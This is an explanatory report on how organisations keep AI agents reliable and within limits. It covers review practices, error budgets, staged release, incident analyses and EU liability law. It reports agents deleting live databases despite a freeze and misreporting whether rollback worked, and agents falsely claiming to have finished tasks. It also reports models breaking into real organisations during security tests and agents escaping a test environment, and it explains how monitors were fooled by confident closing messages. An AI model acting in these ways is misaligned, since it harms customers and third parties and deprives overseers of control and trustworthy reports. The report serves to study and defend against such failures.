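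A deployer can measure how good its own reviewers are. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and an operations team could test its reviewers by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests, including some late in the shift. If reviewers caught all of 20 planted requests, the team could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of requests like those.

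## How teams that run agents keep them within limits

People can review an agent's work more easily when the agent does little between checks. Most teams with agents in use in 2025 seem to have built them to work this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The study first appeared that December, before the machine-learning conference ICML published it.

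### What the teams built

Of the 306 respondents, 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot, and the main results cover only those 86. The agents came from 26 fields, with technology, finance and corporate services the most common. Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers varies a good deal from question to question.

| Finding | Share | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
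| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The agent follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no formal set of test tasks | 75% | 20 interviews |
| The team uses a model without further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| The main users are the company's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |

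An alternative version of the abstract, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, gives the 68% and 74% soon after the number 306, so a reader could easily take them for shares of 306 teams. The 68% is based on 60 answers and the 74% on 31. Even if those answers were random samples, the true shares could range from about 56% to 79% for the first and 57% to 86% for the second. The abstract also says that 74% of teams depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also chose an AI judge. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that use human evaluation, not the share that rely mainly on it.

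One of the predefined workflows helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each stage but cannot reorder the stages or add another. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

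Teams also limited what an agent could change. One agent that investigated outages could read live systems and write bug reports but change nothing else. Another had only the permissions of the employee using it. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for someone to review the work.

### Why a narrower task is more reliable

Frequent checks stop errors from spoiling the rest of a job. The agent in the earlier example gets 99% of its steps right and completes a 50-step loan file correctly 61% of the time. If a clerk checks the file after every ten steps and always spots an error, the agent has to redo only the ten steps since the last check. It then needs about 55 steps on average to produce a correct file, compared with 83 if the clerk checks only at the end and the agent has to start again after an error. The result depends heavily on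 how reliably the clerk spots errors. If she misses half of the faulty batches, only 77% of the files end up correct. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

A fixed workflow is also easier to test. An agent that can choose any of ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible tool sequences. A fixed workflow has only one, and the team can test each stage separately.

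Narrow permissions reduce the cost of an agent's failures, so the agent can be worth using at a lower success rate. If a correct report on an outage saves $100 of an engineer's time and a wrong one wastes $50, an agent that only writes reports is worth using at a success rate above 33%. If the same agent may also act on its diagnosis, and a wrong action costs $10,000, its success rate must be above 99%.

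A predefined workflow is less capable because it fails on any case its designers did not expect. If the workflow is narrow enough, it may not need an agent. In *AI in SRE*, a blog post on Google's use of agents in operations, Malesevic and Heiser advise against replacing processes that ordinary software already automates well. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Among respondents who had, 83% preferred the agent, but people who built an agent are not neutral judges of it.

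### Successful teams and newer agents

The study cannot show that narrow tasks made these agents succeed, because it covers only agents that reached a pilot or production, and teams whose projects failed may have restricted their agents just as tightly. The researchers found many participants through professional networks and Berkeley's events and courses on agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The respondents were also builders, of whom 38% ranked technical performance as their top challenge and 3% ranked governance first, and compliance staff might well have answered differently.

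The interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which also date from 2025 and are now several generations old, so the ten-step figure may no longer describe current practice. In OpenAI's records, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without intervention doubled between March and October 2026, which suggests that agents now need less help.

Google has gone further in its own operations. In *AI in SRE*, the white paper behind the blog post, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe an agent called AI Operator that is the first to respond to alerts from live systems. It investigates the cause, chooses a fix, and tries again if the alert does not clear. It acts alone on minor incidents, but a person must accept its proposal when the operation is critical. The agent has handled thousands of incidents, though the paper does not give its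 success rate. Google also sells the models and tools involved.

An agent that handles single incidents well may still be unable to run a service. On an earlier benchmark of isolated incidents, leading agents found the cause in up to 72.6% of cases and repaired the problem in up to 78.5%. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) introduces faults continuously at a rising rate, so a new one often arrives before the agent has repaired the last. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The two benchmarks use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the results give operations teams good reason to keep people on call for busy nights.

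### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Operations engineers usually judge an agent as they would any other service, by counting its failures over a period and comparing them with a limit set in advance. The method comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that Google started more than 20 years ago. The team first chooses an indicator, normally the number of good events divided by the number of all events. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator, and the error budget is the number of failures the target permits:

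error budget = (1 − target) × number of tasks

If a shop gives its refund agent 10,000 tasks a month and sets a success target of 99%, its error budget is 100 failures. An agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks fails 400 times a month, or about 13 times a day, and uses up that budget in seven and a half days.

The budget matters only if something happens when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written for an imaginary game service, requires a team that has used up its budget to halt all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. It also requires a postmortem, a written analysis of the cause, for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. A freeze makes sense for such a service because, by Thurgood's figure, changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

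A freeze would do little to help an agent that has always succeeded 96% of the time. The shop would do better to narrow the agent's task. If 320 of the 400 monthly failures come from 1,000 exchange requests, the shop can send exchanges to staff. The agent would then fail on 80 of the remaining 9,000 tasks, a success rate of 99.1%. If the failures are spread evenly across request types, the shop has to improve the agent, add a check that catches its mistakes, or accept a lower target.

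Google's *Implementing SLOs* argues against a target of 100%. Each further gain in reliability costs more and benefits customers less, and a team that is allowed no failures can't change its service. An engineer who counts 60 failures by the 20th of the month therefore has no reason to stop the agent. But a critic could reasonably publish all 60, and governance staff may have to answer for each one.

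Chance also affects the count. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% will exceed its budget in nearly half of months, and it needs a rate of about 99.15% to stay within budget in 19 months out of 20. But the gap between 99% and 96% should be obvious within a day or two if somebody notices the failures.

### Failures that look like successes

Failures are much harder to notice in agents than in web servers. In Google's worked example, a request counts as a failure if the server returns an error code, and as a success otherwise. But an agent can tell a customer that her refund is on its way without having issued it, and the server will record a normal response. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that failures involving a user's intent or the order of tool use may not appear in logs, status codes or response times.

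*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed to have completed actions that they had not, using 9,876 published runs on a successor to τ-bench. This happened in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, or about one in ten of all runs in those two settings. It happened in only 3% of failed telecom support runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, although telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

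The table applies the airline figure to the shop's budget of 100 failures, assuming that the team sees every other failure.

| True success rate | Failures a month | Failures the team sees | Success rate the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 100 | 55 | 99.5% |
| 98.2% | 180 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 96.0% | 400 | 220 | 97.8% |

An agent at 98.2% would appear to meet the target while failing almost twice as often as the shop permits.

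Adding an AI judge that reads each conversation may not help much. Given one false success and one real success, random guessing would identify the false one half the time. The best judge Advani tested managed the equivalent of 65%, even with the full task specification, because judges took confident closing messages as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 83% on tasks it had not seen, but it needs a supply of correctly labelled runs. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

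A more direct check compares the agent's claim with the system it was supposed to change. If the agent says it refunded a customer $54.04, the payment service should have a record of that refund. Agents can also run such checks themselves. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on 13 computer-aided design tasks and found that when the agents had to measure their work first, false claims of completion fell from 22 in 156 attempts to 5, and correct results rose from 64% to 78%. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and measuring helps only where there is something definite to measure. A payment record can show that a refund was made, but not that the customer was entitled to it.

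To estimate the success rate, people have to grade a random sample of tasks. If staff fully check 300 tasks a month, they should find about three failures at a true success rate of 99%, four or five at 98.5%, and about 12 at 96%. That is enough to distinguish 99% from 96%, but not from 98.5%. The sample can therefore reveal a serious decline but cannot show precisely how much of the error budget remains.

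Experience from live use also supports having people read outputs. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with more than 4,000 automatic tests. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, some of which had lasted for weeks. However, Wu included only incidents in which the automatic indicators had stayed normal for a time, which partly explains the tests' poor record.

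### Failures of unequal weight

An error budget counts a badly worded email and a deleted customer database as one failure each. Under Thurgood's 20% rule, an incident with 21 bad emails would require a postmortem, while the deletion would not unless it made later requests fail. In an ordinary web service, the deletion usually would make later requests fail, so the number of failed requests roughly measures severity. But an agent can overpay a supplier in an otherwise successful run without causing any later request to fail.

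Teams can set a separate, much stricter limit for severe failures, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for safety, but they can't easily show that an agent meets it. By the 3/n rule, a month of 10,000 tasks without a severe failure only supports a rate below about one in 3,300. A team that cannot tolerate one such failure a year has to block any action that could cause one or require approval for it, because counting failures will reveal the problem too late.

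### Changes outside the deployer's control

An agent's behaviour can change even when the team running it freezes its own software, because the supplier can change the model or the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It also introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep messages short, which made the agent's code worse.

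None of these changes altered the underlying models, so a deployer that kept using the same model would still have received them. They affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. The bug passed human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by staff, and took more than a week to find. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline from the instruction on length, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If a drop of three percentage points carried over to the shop's refunds, an agent that exactly met its 99% target would fall to 96%, the rate at which it runs out of budget in a week.

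Some teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break their workflows. Many also avoided training models further because they would have to repeat the work after each upgrade. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) still lists changing models among the challenges that seven technology leaders expect in 2027.

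### Releasing in stages and testing again

Staged release limits how much damage a bad version can do before anyone detects it. The shop could give a new version 5% of its refund tasks, or about 17 a day, and have staff check every result. If the first 300 tasks, which would take 18 days, produced no failures, the shop could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. A version that succeeded 96% of the time would probably fail within the first two days. It would cause about 12 failures over the whole trial, compared with about 240 if it handled every refund task for the same 18 days. The delay is a drawback if the old version is worse, and few teams could wait 18 days for every small change to an instruction.

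Google increases both an agent's authority and its share of the work in stages. At the lowest of its five levels, people do everything. At the next levels, agents first investigate, then carry out fixes that a person has approved, and then act alone in specified situations. At the highest level, an agent handles an entire incident and changes its plan as it goes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that an agent may act alone only after sustained success on incidents for which experts have verified the right response. When the risk is unusually high, the software reduces an agent's authority by sending any request to act alone to a person.

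The agent sends every proposed action to a separate control program instead of operating Google's infrastructure directly. The program checks that the action relates to an open incident and does not conflict with another action already under way. It also does a dry run to predict the effects without changing anything. Before an agent can move traffic away from a group of servers, the program confirms that other servers have room for it. It applies the same rule to requests from people. Engineers can pause all agent actions at once with an emergency control. A shop could apply the same principle cheaply by having its payment system cap total refunds per hour, whether a person or an agent requests them.

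Pan, Hong and Xie, the reliability engineers, likewise want every consequential action to pass a check that the agent cannot switch off. They suggest matching the response to the danger, with extra logging at the lowest level, a pause and a request for confirmation at the next, and isolation of the whole system at the highest. They would also monitor sequences of actions, because several permitted steps can add up to something nobody authorised.

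Such limits matter more as it becomes harder to return to an earlier version of the code. When agents write much of a company's code, dozens of changes may follow a faulty one before anyone notices the fault, and undoing them all could remove a security fix. Google's white paper therefore recommends building new features so that engineers can switch off a faulty feature without undoing other changes.

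Teams have to test an agent again after each change. Google runs its operations agents every night on recent real incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. An AI judge grades the reasoning, but ordinary software checks the final action, which must match the verified fix exactly, including the program and version number. This division fits Advani's finding that AI judges are easily misled about whether a task is complete. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It has also promised gradual releases, and trial periods for any change that might make the agent less capable.

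Retesting works best against failures that have happened before. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the system's governance checks had prevented none of them, but checks added afterwards would have blocked 87% from happening again. Wu also found 67 checks that had run for months without testing anything, and now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

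## What incident reports show, and how each group reads them

Operations teams can also build tests from failures at other organisations if the published accounts include the agent's instructions, what it could access, what it did, and how the organisation recovered. Many public accounts omit at least one of these, so readers can easily settle on the explanation they already favoured.

### The Replit deletion

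In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds applications from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

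The Stack, a technology news site, doubted that the case deserved so much alarm. Lemkin had put the project together quickly to test the product, and Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback function. He also never published his exact instructions, so outsiders can't tell how clearly he had forbidden changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, nevertheless accepted that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

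The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, like the shop's rule that customers must confirm a return. Separate databases protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge an agent's claim about what it had deleted.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company in a staging environment, a copy of a service for testing changes. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent then deleted the live database and its attached backups with a single command.

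On the blog of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained how the deletion happened. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer and used it to order Railway's system to delete a storage volume. Because the token was valid, the system carried out the order as it would have for a person. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described 30 hours of trouble for a small firm whose customers cannot run their businesses without its software.

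Railway recovered all the data and changed the command the agent had used. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions ordered by software took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that the 48-hour delay now applies to both.

Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same command eleven days earlier and did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. PocketOS therefore could not have counted on recovering its data.

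### Four readings of one deletion

People in each of the four roles can find support for their view in the PocketOS case.

| Reading | Who tends to favour it | Support in this case | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixable flaw in the model or its set-up | Developers | The agent used a token it had come across to delete live data during a staging task | Why one command could destroy so much |
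| Agents are not ready | Critics | A leading model made the mistake on routine work | How many similar tasks went well |
| A failure of accountability | Governance staff | An agent working on a test copy could reach customers' live data | Which company should have prevented this |
| A missing guard or backup | Operations engineers | The deletion took effect at once and removed the backups too | Why the agent sent the command |

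The facts best support the engineers' reading. With a 48-hour delay or a recent backup stored elsewhere, the incident would have been an interruption rather than a loss, whatever the agent's reasons. The earlier customer's loss suggests that the lack of a delay was dangerous even without an agent.

The developers' reading also holds, because the loss required both the agent's command and a system that could not undo it. As an invented example, suppose one session in 10,000 ends with such a command, which costs $500,000 if it cannot be undone. The expected loss is $50 per session. A model that makes the mistake a tenth as often reduces this to $5. A delay that limits the damage to $5,000 reduces it to 50 cents, and the two together reduce it to 5 cents. A company that adds the delay first therefore still gains from a better model.

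Governance staff can fairly ask who allowed the access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. In Abdelwahab's account, the agent found a token on the computer, which leaves open whether anybody made that decision. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. But the car-rental firms were customers of PocketOS, so PocketOS had to answer to them even for faults in its suppliers' products.

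The critics' reading needs the most evidence beyond this case. One deletion is enough to show that a deployer should not give an agent unrestricted credentials for live data and trust it to be careful, but not that agents are unready for work in which they cannot reach such data.

The "confession" in Crane's title adds little to any of the readings. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates new text that may not describe what caused the action, so a log of commands is much better evidence. Replit's agent also produced an apology, and it was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered.

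### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. The tests asked each model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models with internet access. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

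In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran before the hosting site removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic halted its security tests the day it found the first signs of a problem. It notified the organisations and worked with those it could reach to repair the damage. It has since strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments, and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards.

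In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In their written reasoning, the models repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

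The new conclusion rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

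The misconfiguration and the flaw in the models are therefore both valid explanations. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented every incident. Ross McKerchar likewise argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos before the September assessment, that ordinary security measures decide how such cases turn out. This is the practical lesson for an operations engineer, since a company can check a network connection more easily than a model's judgement. But if a developer only closed the connection, the same model could still act recklessly through the next gap.

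Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suspected that the July disclosure was partly marketing, because it advertised how capable the models were. That motive is possible, but it doesn't explain the September assessment well, in which Anthropic replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. The company has also given METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

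Anthropic also checked which of its controls would have worked. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led it to judge that no real harm was occurring. Confident closing messages similarly misled Advani's AI judges. A monitor is safer if it also checks what the agent did against records the agent did not write.

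### California's suit against OpenAI

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, turning the accountability reading into a legal claim.

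The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of these incidents from investigators.

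California argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. It wants financial penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. A binding order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

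OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes the company's spokesperson saying that it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The company had already said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

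Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Evaluators such as METR have also told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on prompts to control models under test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a weakness that many developers share can still be foreseeable. Anthropic disclosed its incidents after the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures don't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. The court will need evidence from before July, such as internal warnings and the signs of escape that OpenAI allegedly missed.

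California's case also depends on the engineers' reading. To argue that OpenAI is responsible for the attack, the state has to show which guards were missing and that OpenAI could have added them. In an August letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, several states had already criticized OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was actually isolated. A few days earlier, Anthropic had listed the same kind of check among the measures that could have prevented its own incidents. California's allegations remain unproven, and they concern a developer's experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a customer's agent fails.

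### Incidents without a count of runs

A count of 80 losses of control can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of tests and a definition of losing control. Collections of cases from deployers have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, but one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has good reason to collect the failures, but nobody has a similar reason to collect the uneventful runs.

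An incident rate can mislead even when the number of runs is known. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no others as severe, which makes the rate seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the risk when a model has been told to attack something and can reach the real internet. When Anthropic recreated one such situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A deployer needs the rate for its own tasks and permissions, which may differ greatly from all of these.

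Dramatic failures are much more likely to become public. Typical headlines include TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A wrong refund of $12 does not make the news. Suppose agents delete ten databases and issue 10,000 wrong refunds in a year, and the press covers half the deletions but only one refund in 10,000. Wrong refunds would be a thousand times as common as deletions, but a reader would find five deletions and one refund, and might conclude that deletions were five times as common.

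Some serious failures also go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected the break-in. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January, about seven months before the company found it, and its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. If a break-in can go undetected for that long, a false statement to one customer may never be discovered. The false claims of success that Advani found in agents' runs would rarely prompt an incident report, because the customer and the shop may both think the task is done.

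Support forums contain cases that the press never covers, as well as false alarms. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported that he had asked Railway's agent to analyse a connection error and that it had deleted a disk holding about 400 megabytes of backups. The thread had no replies when he marked it as solved. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, another customer, danniel-porto, believed that the agent had erased a live database. According to Railway's automated reply, his screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the deletion had probably never happened. A researcher counting incidents from forum posts would have to investigate each one.

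### What databases and reporting schemes add

Incident databases make it easier to find cases that share a cause. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts incidents by industry, type of harm and who suffered it. An engineer who compares the Replit and PocketOS entries can see that both agents destroyed live data during development work. The engineer could then test an agent for this risk by putting a fake token for the live system in a staging environment and counting how often the agent tries to use it.

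The entries need checking, however. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway restored everything. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's report on PocketOS reproduces a Tom's Hardware article, and its Replit entry includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), so a database entry and the article behind it are not separate confirmations.

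Voluntary and legally required reporting schemes can reveal failures that companies would prefer not to publicise, but only if someone has noticed them. Even then, a reluctant company may disclose little. California, for example, complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

An incident-reporting scheme would be more useful if it also collected the number of runs and the access each agent had. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights took off as well as how many crashed. The scheme should also count near misses. When a 48-hour delay lets a company undo an agent's deletion, there may be no loss to report, but the agent still made the same mistake.

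## Laws, supervision and contracts that bind organisations using agents

A company whose agent has lost data or misled a customer may have to account for it to a court, regulator, client or insurer. They rarely need to know the agent's average success rate. A judge, for example, wants to know what the agent told one customer, and a bank examiner wants to see that the bank's checks still work. An organisation's obligations therefore affect which evidence of reliability it needs to collect. Several of these obligations changed in 2026.

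### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases most of its duties on a system's purpose. Annex III, its main list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment, decisions about promotion and dismissal, access to education and public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list does not cover a shop's refund agent, but it would if the shop also used the agent to sort job applications. It covers a bank's agent that scores consumers' loan applications, but generally not agents that assess companies, pay suppliers or look for fraud. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task within a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless it profiles individuals.

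Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank using an agent, must follow the instructions of the provider (the Act's term for a developer), assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the agent. It must report serious incidents, and it must suspend use if it has reason to think the agent is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. It must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, although financial law may set a different period for banks. Six months can be too short. Anthropic found the fourth of its security incidents about seven months after it happened, and a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted them by then.

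Providers have a matching duty under Article 14 to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A bank can easily document that it has trained overseers and a stop button. But Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands, so the bank would need something like a test with planted errors to show that its oversight works.

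Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a reliability requirement. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A provider could state an average success rate without saying whether repeated runs agree, so a bank that must treat identical applicants alike should also ask for pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task.

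European technical standards are meant to supply the detail missing from the EU AI Act, which presumes that systems that meet the standards comply with the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

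The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postpones the high-risk duties. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives 29 June as the date of its final adoption, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date it took effect. The table also includes the EU's new product liability rules.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
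|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for generators that were on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

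A shop's refund agent is therefore already subject to one duty under the Act, the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer this duty. The high-risk duties will not apply to the bank's loan agent for another year. Even then, the Act largely exempts systems already in use until their design changes significantly. Suppliers may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, so it matters whether a new model counts as a significant change.

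According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer can also become a provider by selling a system under its own name, modifying it substantially, or putting it to a high-risk use. A shop that used its refund agent to sort job applications would itself have to meet the design and accuracy requirements, and could not rely on its supplier's tests of how the agent handles refunds.

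### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, such as family photographs that an agent deletes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it. A customer whose $54.04 refund never arrived would have to rely on other law, as would PocketOS, whose deleted records belonged to a business.

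Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A developer could therefore lose a case because it kept poor records.

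Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that come from updates under their control. If an agent deletes the photographs after its fourth update, the developer will need test results for the version running at the time, because tests of the launch version will be of little help in court.

### What agents tell customers and agree to

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its software's answers concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812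 including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and the chatbot's error rate played no part in the decision. Records of testing and corrections might have helped the airline show reasonable care, but a 99% success rate alone would not have changed what the chatbot told Moffatt. If a shop's agent succeeds in 99% of 10,000 monthly refund tasks, up to 100 customers a month could have a similar complaint. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but any company that puts a chatbot on its own website would struggle to argue that the same reasoning does not apply.

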